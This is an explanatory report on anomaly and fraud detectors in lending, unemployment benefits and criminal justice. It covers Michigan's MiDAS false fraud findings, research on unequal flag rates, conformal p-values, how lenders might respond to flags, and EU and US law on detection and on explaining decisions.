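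### Refunds, lawsuits and a later audit

By August 2017, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, or about $470 per reversed finding. That average seems low given the fourfold penalties, perhaps because many people had not yet paid. A refund would do little for someone who had already lost a home.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the plaintiffs argued that the agency's use of MiDAS had violated their right to due process. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages over such violations if the law offers no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The article put the number of affected workers at about 40,000.

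MiDAS later made errors in the other direction. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that state auditors examined a 20-month period and found that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and might have missed $840 million as a result. The auditors said the agency had programmed the software incorrectly. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the agency said it would replace its old technology.

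### What carries over to lending and criminal justice

MiDAS applied fixed rules to benefit claims. A lender's or court's detector would have different rules and a different base rate, so the 85% figure does not estimate how often it would be wrong. A flag on a benefit claim also interrupts payments that an unemployed person depends on, whereas a loan applicant can sometimes go to another lender.

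However, a discrepancy in lending or criminal justice can be mistaken for dishonesty, as it was in Michigan. A loan applicant's stated income may be higher than the income in her tax record because she recently got a raise. A man on probation may give an account of his job that doesn't match his employer's records because the employer uses its parent company's name. Both mismatches are real, but neither person lied, so the rate at which a detector finds mismatches would overstate how often it finds lies.

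### Why detectors flag small groups more often

Outlier detectors flag rare records, and members of a small group often have records that are rare in the data as a whole. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) points out that what counts as mainstream behaviour may just be what the majority does. Two studies from the same year measured the consequences.

Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, tested an autoencoder on several datasets in which the larger group was four times the size of the smaller one. They arranged the data so that 5% of each group were true outliers, meaning the cases the detector was supposed to find. An unbiased detector would have had little reason to flag one group more than the other. The researchers also built a fairer version, called FairOD. These are the shares of each group that the two detectors flagged:

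| Data | Larger and smaller group | Ordinary detector | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | Over 25; 25 and under | 4.45%; 6.40% | 4.68%; 6.60% |
| Tweets | Mainstream dialect; African-American dialect | 3.69%; 10.15% | 4.88%; 5.32% |
| US census | Men; women | 3.58%; 4.33% | 4.97%; 5.11% |

In the tweet data, the true outliers were abusive messages, and the dialect labels were a language model's estimates. The detector flagged 10.15% of the tweets in African-American dialect, but only 5% of the tweets in that dialect were abusive, so at least half of those flags were false alarms. In the credit-card data, the true outliers were customers who had fallen behind on payments, so the credit-card results are evidence about unequal flagging in lending but not about detecting forged applications.

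FairOD is an autoencoder that is also trained to reduce the correlation between a person's anomaly score and their group, and to preserve the ordinary detector's ranking of people within each group. Without the second goal, it could equalise flag rates by flagging people in one group at random. It requires each person's group label during training but not when scoring a new record.

Shekhar and colleagues say the method consistently brings flag rates close to equal. It did so for tweets and census records, but it made almost no difference in the credit-card data, which is the closest of these datasets to a lender's. The detector still flagged the younger customers about 40% more often.

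Equal flag rates are also only a rough guide to fairness. If one group manipulates its records more often, a lender that flags all groups at the same rate will miss more of that group's manipulation. The researchers warn that if the rates are unequal, the imbalance can grow when the lender trains another model on the flagged cases, because it will have found more cases in the group where it looked harder.

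Checking a detector's fairness one trait at a time can miss unfair treatment of people with a particular combination of traits. Davidson and Ravi, in *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection*, imagine a detector that flags two married men and two unmarried women but passes two unmarried men and two married women. Half of the flagged people are women and half are married, as in the whole group, so the detector looks fair on each trait separately, even though it flags every married man and no married women.

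Their test searches for a description, built from protected traits, that fits all the flagged people but few others. In this example, "male or unmarried" fits all four flagged people and only two of the others. Davidson and Ravi applied the test to the output of five standard detectors on US census data. For each detector, they found a description that fitted everyone flagged and only about 0.4 to 0.6 times as many unflagged people.

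By that measure, all five detectors were unfair. The study does not show that the flags were wrong, since the census data had no known cheats. Detectors also failed the test on eight other datasets, but those results matter less because the traits were whatever categories the data contained, and not all were protected.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but can increase the ratio between different groups' false-alarm rates. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) examines a simpler kind of screening, which raises an alert when a person's record matches at least a given number of attributes. In census data, Asian-Pacific Islander men averaged 3.68 matches and Black women 1.49. With a threshold of three matches, the false-alarm rates were 69.6% for the men and 16.9% for the women, a ratio of 4.1. With a threshold of seven, the rates were 7.7% and about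 0.1%, a ratio of 107.

The ratio of 107 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on a single woman out of the 1,399 in the data. But the ratio was already 30 at six matches, where it depends on about nine women. In percentage points, the gap narrowed from about 53 to under 8. A lender that tightens its threshold will therefore avoid wrongly flagging many people in every group, but those it still wrongly flags may come mostly from one group.

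### Thin files and recent immigrants

In lending, people with little or no credit history are an obvious concern. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* reports that the CFPB has corrected its widely cited 2015 estimate of how many Americans had no credit record in 2010, from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. By 2020 the number had fallen to 7 million, or 2.7% of adults.

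The correction also moved a similar number of people into the group with a record but no score. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) counts 25 million adults with files too thin to score and 7 million with no record. Together, these two groups make up about 12% of adults.

Suppose a 45-year-old engineer moved to the United States last year. She earns $95,000, has one credit card that is eight months old, and has no earlier American address. Each fact is ordinary on its own, but most people of her age and income have had credit accounts for twenty years, so the combination is a conditional anomaly. She may have an excellent credit history abroad, but it doesn't appear in her American credit file.

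The way the lender stores missing information can make matters worse. If the software enters a zero for the age of a mortgage she has never had, a distance-based detector will treat the zero as a real measurement and place her far from everyone with a mortgage. A lender can reduce this problem by recording "no such account" separately, but can't remove it completely, because a person invented for a fraudulent application would also have a short file and no earlier addresses.

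Recent immigrants may also be missing from the records used to define what is normal. If a lender has mostly approved people with long credit histories, it has few records of honest borrowers with short histories to compare a new applicant with. When it wrongly refuses such an applicant, it loses the chance to add one.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values turn the percentile method of setting a threshold into a guaranteed cap on the false-alarm rate. The lender ranks the new application's score among those of n honest records that it did not use to build the detector, with low scores meaning unusual:

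p = (1 + number of reference records with a score as low or lower) / (n + 1)

If four of the 999 reference records score as low as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the lender flags applications with p at or below 0.01, an honest applicant has at most a 1% chance of being flagged.

If an honest applicant comes from the same population as the 999 reference records, her score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being among the lowest ten. This holds for any detector, good or bad, but it doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate.

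The number of reference records limits how low the lender can set the false-alarm rate. With n records, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 records.

The cap also holds only on average over the reference sets the lender might have drawn. With 999 records and a target of 0.1%, the lender has about a one in 20 chance of drawing a set that gives an actual false-alarm rate above 0.3%. In the example at the start, a rate of 0.3% would lower precision from 82% to 60%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter method whose guarantee holds for the particular data the lender has. The paper also gives an upper confidence limit on any detector's false-alarm rate at each threshold.

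A lender can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false alarms. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts all m p-values from lowest to highest. To keep the rate at or below q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m, then flags the k applications with the lowest p-values.

If a lender screens 100,000 applications with a limit of 20%, and 550 have p-values of 0.001 or less, the cutoff for the 550th is 0.20 × 550/100,000 = 0.0011, so the lender can flag all 550. The lender would expect about 100 honest applications to have p-values that low, which is 18% of the 550. If a weaker detector found only 300 applications with p-values that low, the cutoff would be 0.0006 and those 300 would fail the test.

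All the p-values depend on the same reference records, so if those records happen to be unusually tidy, many honest applicants will look suspicious at once. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in controlling the false discovery rate, and Bates and colleagues prove that it can still be controlled. But this control holds on average, so the share of false flags in a particular month could be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives bounds on the actual share.

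All these guarantees depend on new honest applicants resembling the reference records, and they might not if the lender opens a branch in a city with many recent immigrants. Even when they do, a 2% cap on false alarms overall allows a 6% rate for the group in the earlier example. The lender could give that group its own cap by comparing its members only with each other, but it would need enough honest records from the group and a lawful way to use people's membership in it.

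### What to do with a flag

Even a well-calibrated detector leaves the lender to decide what a flag should lead to. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which proposes a detector for tabular data, warns that false positives can cause unnecessary investigations or automated denials. For the 2,440 flagged applications in the first example, the main options are:

| Response | Effect on the 1,990 honest applicants | Effect on the 450 manipulated applications |
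|---|---|---|
| Refuse | All lose the loan | All stopped, though the applicant may try again |
| Delay | All wait, and some lose a purchase that depended on the loan | Nothing changes unless someone uses the time to check |
| Ask for documents | Most can clear themselves, but some lack the papers or miss the request | Some applicants give up, and others send forgeries |
| Send to an employee | Depends on what the employee can verify | Depends on what the employee can verify |

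Refusing everyone flagged is cheap to administer but makes little sense when only 18% of flags are correct. A delay does nothing by itself, and in criminal justice it can seriously harm a defendant, who may spend it in jail.

Asking for documents is usually better, provided that the lender doesn't treat a failure to reply as an admission of fraud, as the Michigan agency did. Suppose 20% of the honest applicants never reply, because they have moved or don't understand the letter, and 90% of the dishonest ones never reply either. The group that doesn't reply then contains 398 honest applicants and 405 dishonest ones, so even with these generous assumptions, someone in it is about as likely to be honest as not. Trying again by phone would be a small burden compared with the harm of a false accusation.

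The request should also be specific. In the case of the laid-off woman with $7,800 in wages, the agency could have asked her employer which weeks she worked. A general demand that she prove her innocence would have been harder to answer and less informative. Recent immigrants may need more flexibility over documents, such as permission to use a foreign bank statement.

At 20 minutes a file, human review of 2,440 flags would take about 800 hours, but the roughly 550 flags at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would take fewer than 200. The reviewer also needs information the detector didn't have. Someone who only rereads the same record will find the same oddity, and may take it as confirmation. In Michigan, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the unemployment agency's decisions that reached them in the year to September 2016, and the agency said that hearings often brought out facts it had not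 previously received. It could have asked for some of those facts before deciding.

A sensible order is for the lender to check with an outside source first, then ask the applicant about anything still unexplained, and then have an employee decide. The lender could reserve immediate refusal for records that cannot be true, but it should still let the applicant correct a typing error.

### When the record is true but unusual

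A person refused a loan can sometimes get the decision changed by, for example, paying off a credit card. Computer scientists call this recourse. *Framing Algorithmic Recourse for Anomaly Detection* (Datta, Chen and Ramakrishnan, 2022) extends the idea to people and firms flagged by an anomaly detector. The paper's program, CARAT, estimates how likely each entry in a record is, given the others. It then replaces the unlikely entries with more typical ones and keeps the versions that the detector scores as least unusual.

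The researchers tested CARAT on shipping records, where this advice can be useful. A trading company whose shipments keep getting flagged might be able to change its route or supplier. The method is much less suitable for an honest loan applicant, because it treats an anomaly as an altered version of a normal record, and the engineer's record has not been altered. CARAT might suggest a longer credit history, which she can't acquire this month, and entering one anyway would be fraud.

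The first half of the method could still help her. If the lender told her that her short credit history looked odd, she would know to bring a credit report from her previous country. A forger could learn from the same explanation which entry to fix, so the lender should accept the new information only after confirming it with the foreign credit bureau.

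## What the law requires of detection and owes to those flagged

A lender that uses a detector faces two legal questions. One is whether the law requires it to look for manipulated inputs, and the other is what it must tell an applicant whose record it flags. European law has an answer to both, while US law deals mainly with the second.

### The EU duty to guard against manipulated inputs

The EU's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The list in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending, or help judges research facts and apply the law. The Luxembourg bank's overdraft model would probably qualify where it scored individuals. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk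 AI systems* (2026) count a payment service as essential even when the credit is only a temporary overdraft attached to it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs. This includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is a fair definition of adversarial inputs. The article sets no detection rate and names no method, so a lender might comply with a validity check and a retrained model, without ever running a statistical detector.

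The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also leaves gaps. An intruder who edits stored fields is clearly covered. An applicant who lies on her own form is harder to classify, because the lender invited her to fill it in. A probation officer who adjusts an answer is an authorised user, and an owner who misleads an auditor is not a third party.

A neighbouring paragraph partly fills the gaps by requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. This duty covers errors made without bad intent, so a check that catches a clerk's dropped digit would help to meet it. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender creates roughly this kind of loop if it wrongly refuses recent immigrants and so never collects the records that would make them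 look normal.

Article 15 does not mention false alarms. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, but they could apparently do so without reporting how many honest people a detector flags.

### Is the detector part of the credit model?

Annex III exempts "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" from its credit-scoring entry. The European Commission gives anomaly detection in credit applications as an example. A system whose main purpose is fraud detection stays outside the high-risk category even when its output feeds into the credit assessment.

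Another passage in the same guidelines points the other way. When several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, the European Commission treats them as one system, so that developers cannot escape the rules by splitting a product into parts. For a detector attached to a credit model, the result probably depends on how the lender uses the flag:

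| Arrangement | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A separate tool finds forged bank statements and sends them to an employee | Outside | Its main purpose is to detect fraud |
| A separate detector passes its anomaly score to the credit model as another input | Unclear | The two passages conflict |
| One product scores applicants and marks down those who look unusual | Inside | The detector helps to set the credit score |
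| The lender retrains its credit model on manipulated examples | Inside | There is no separate detector |

For the unclear case, the guidelines' treatment of similar systems favours judging a detector by what it does. A fraud feature in a life insurance model falls outside the high-risk category only if it is a separate system. A money-laundering detector may be high-risk if it is linked to a credit model and also intended to assess creditworthiness. A developer would also struggle to argue that a detector is both the credit model's protection under Article 15 and an unrelated product.

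A regulator could check what the lender does after confirming that a flagged applicant told the truth. If the lender still refuses her because her record is unusual, it is using the flag as part of its lending decision rather than to detect fraud.

The classification matters to her as well as to the developer, because Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. A detector outside that category doesn't trigger this right. The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not be binding. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach.

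The reoffending entry in Annex III has no exception for fraud detection, but it does have one for minor tasks. The European Commission would exempt a validity check that flags inconsistencies in a probation officer's form, such as mismatched dates of offence or custody. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so an AI version of the COMPAS Lie Scale, which judges someone's honesty from their answers, would probably not qualify. It might also count as one of the "polygraphs or similar tools" that Annex III lists separately.

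### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and reoffending assessments, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

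A private lender's model that is already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which would include most probation tools, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If adding a detector counted as a significant change, the rule for private lenders would give a bank with an old, poorly protected model a reason not to add one.

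There is also no agreed technical account yet of what adequate resilience means. Developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that developers can't count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards.

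### Decisions without a human

European applicants already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether or not a detector is high-risk. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what national law may authorise, so some countries could allow more automation here than others.

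In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, which then declined to tell her how it weighted her data. Before the ruling, lenders could argue that Article 22 did not apply to the bureau because it only calculated a number and the bank made the decision. The court rejected that argument because it would leave a gap in her protection. The bureau would say it had decided nothing, and the bank would not know how the score worked.

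The same reasoning should cover a fraud-detection company that sells flags to banks. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whom the company flags, after an employee has glanced at each file. The employee's signature would be unlikely to save the bank's argument, since the flag effectively decides the outcome. If the employee calls employers and clears 60 of the 100, the flag has only started an inquiry. (Both figures are invented, and the court gave no percentage.)

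In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court decided what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check, and the GDPR entitled her to this information. The court held that the company that scored her had to explain, in terms she could follow, which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that the company might tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

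A flagged loan applicant might learn, for example, that her record would have passed with two more years of credit history. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see. National law cannot allow companies to withhold information whenever it contains a trade secret.

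### "Your application was anomalous"

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can request them. There is no general exception for suspected fraud. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rules out telling an applicant only that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

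Consider the engineer who moved to the United States last year and has one credit card, eight months old. A detector flags her application and the lender refuses it without further checks. Here are four things its letter might say:

| Stated reason | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| "Your application was anomalous" | No. It reports that she failed a test without naming anything in her record |
| "You did not pass our fraud checks" | No. This is an internal standard under another name |
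| "Length of credit history" | Probably, if that was what mainly caused the flag |
| "Unable to verify income" | Only if the lender tried to verify her income and refused her because it could not |

The first answer fails because an anomaly score is subject to the same rules as any other score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that automatically refuses an applicant because of a single negative factor must disclose that factor. A lender that refuses every applicant whose score passes the detector's threshold must therefore work out what caused each applicant to pass it.

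According to the same commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can list "length of residence" without adding "too short". The engineer could therefore receive a lawful letter that doesn't mention the detector or suggest that anyone suspected her of lying.

Conditional anomalies are harder to explain because the detector reacted to the combination of the applicant's income, age and short credit history. Naming only one field in the letter would be incomplete, but naming all three might be misleading. With an autoencoder, the field with the largest reconstruction error may not be the one that is wrong. If the letter named that field, it would describe the detector correctly but lead the applicant to check the wrong entry.

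The combination also includes her age, which the Act protects. Regulation B allows a scoring system to use age if the system is statistically sound and does not count age against applicants 62 or older. The lender must have built the system by comparing creditworthy applicants with uncreditworthy ones. A detector built only from honest records involves no such comparison, so the reason "your file is short for someone of 45" could be specific but unlawful. The safest solution is to leave age out of the detector.

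A lender can avoid some of these problems by asking for documents before it decides. If an application is incomplete, Regulation B lets the lender send a notice that lists what is missing and sets a reasonable deadline. An applicant who misses the deadline is not entitled to another notice. Honest applicants sometimes fail to reply, and they would never receive a reason for the refusal.

If a bank reports a suspicious loan application to the US Treasury, federal law forbids the bank to tell the applicant about the report. If the bank refuses the loan, it must still give the applicant a true reason, such as that the employer did not recognise the payslip.

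### US guidance and disparate impact since 2025

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. In 2022, it said that a lender cannot excuse a vague reason by saying its model is too complicated to explain. In 2023, it warned lenders against picking the closest item from the bureau's sample list when that item doesn't reflect the real reason. Circulars are only guidance, which the bureau now favors much less, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the status of any circular.

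The law on unequal results has become less certain. Regulation B's commentary long recognised disparate impact, the principle that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others without sufficient business justification. This was the obvious way to challenge a detector that wrongly flagged three times as many immigrants as other applicants. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the principle from Regulation B.

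Under the proposed wording, an applicant would generally have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, for example by choosing a field because it stood in for national origin. Intent would be very hard to prove because a detector's designer may never have thought about national origin. Other laws still matter. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also use their own laws, as Massachusetts did in July 2025 when it reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over alleged disparate impact in its automated lending, including a rule that rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

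Calculating false-alarm rates for each group is still useful under a weaker federal rule. A lender that measures them will learn which honest customers it is turning away and have an answer if a state regulator asks.

### What a defendant can see and dispute

The leading US case on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the scores, because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

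The court ruled against him because he had seen the scores and could check the information behind them, which came from public records and his own answers. Judges could consider the scores but could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

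The distinction between inputs and formula works reasonably well for a mistaken record but badly for a flag. If a report lists five arrests and Loomis had three, he can prove the error without knowing how much an arrest counts. A defendant flagged by the COMPAS consistency check can reread all his answers, but he can't explain the contradiction because he doesn't know which 37 pairs of questions the software compared. The warnings in *Loomis* concern the risk scores, so a judge who reads them doesn't learn how often a flag is false.

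The Kansas Court of Appeals went further on access in *State v. Walls* (2017). A judge had used a risk assessment to set a man's probation conditions, but the man had received only a summary of it. The court held that he was entitled to the full assessment because he could not otherwise challenge its accuracy. A defendant with that right could at least ask to see the answers that triggered an alert. In either state, a defence lawyer could argue that courts should give an unexplained flag no weight.

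Defendants have much less use for a detector that finds tampering by officials. The excess of federal drug cases just above 280 grams does not show which cases belong to it. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court refused to overturn a death sentence based on statistics about race, because they did not prove that anyone had discriminated in McCleskey's own case. A defendant whose drugs were recorded at 284 grams would face the same objection. He can dispute the evidence for the weight, and his lawyer may decide from the statistics that this is worth doing, but the statistics alone probably won't be enough to succeed.

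### Explaining a flag without teaching people to avoid it

Lenders and the makers of risk tools have a real reason to be secretive. Explanations go to dishonest applicants as well as honest ones, and a broker who collects dozens of refusal letters can learn what to change if they keep citing stated income. Some detectors, such as a count of how often a credit card changes authorized users, are useful only while nobody knows about them. The losses from successful fraud fall partly on honest borrowers, who pay higher interest rates.

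Secrecy keeps people who are flagged from defending themselves. Most of the people flagged in the earlier lending example were honest, so secrecy would mostly withhold information from people who could have used it to clear their names. In Michigan, honest people who were flagged often could not present their facts until they appealed. Secrecy also shields bad detectors from scrutiny, because outsiders cannot tell whether a flag reflects fraud or just unusual circumstances.

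An explanation can also give away less than one might expect. Suppose a broker's client is flagged for stated income, one of six fields on the application, and the limit for passing lies somewhere between $40,000 and $90,000. Without an explanation, the broker can identify the field in at most five more applications by changing one field at a time. Six further applications, each halving the possible income range, then find the limit to within $800. The explanation saves up to five of these 11 attempts, because the lender's decisions already reveal most of the answer. This assumes that the lender would tolerate so many applications, and a limit on repeat attempts would probably protect it better than a vague letter.

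The risk of explaining a flag depends largely on whether the applicant can fake the evidence that would clear her. Telling her that her stated income needs confirmation does little to help her lie if the lender gets the figure from the tax office, but telling her that incomes below $72,000 pass without a check shows her what false figure to state. A lender can therefore explain which fact is in doubt and what evidence would settle it without disclosing the threshold or the weights. Regulation B permits this, and *Loomis* draws a similar line. The European ruling may require more, since telling an applicant how different data would have changed the result can come close to revealing the threshold.

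The compromise is weakest where no outside source can check a person's answers. No official database records whether a defendant loses his temper, for example, so if COMPAS published its 37 pairs, a coached defendant could simply make his answers match. But asking a flagged person about his contradictory answers would reveal only a few pairs, and only to him, after he had already answered.

When an explanation would expose the method, someone independent can examine the method in private. The Court of Justice took this approach to trade secrets. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court similarly granted the defence access to the source code of a DNA analysis program under a protective order, which restricts who may see it. This makes sense when years in prison are at stake, but it is far less practical for ordinary refusals of credit. Few people would go to court over those,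 although the customer in the Austrian case did so over a phone contract worth about €10 a month.
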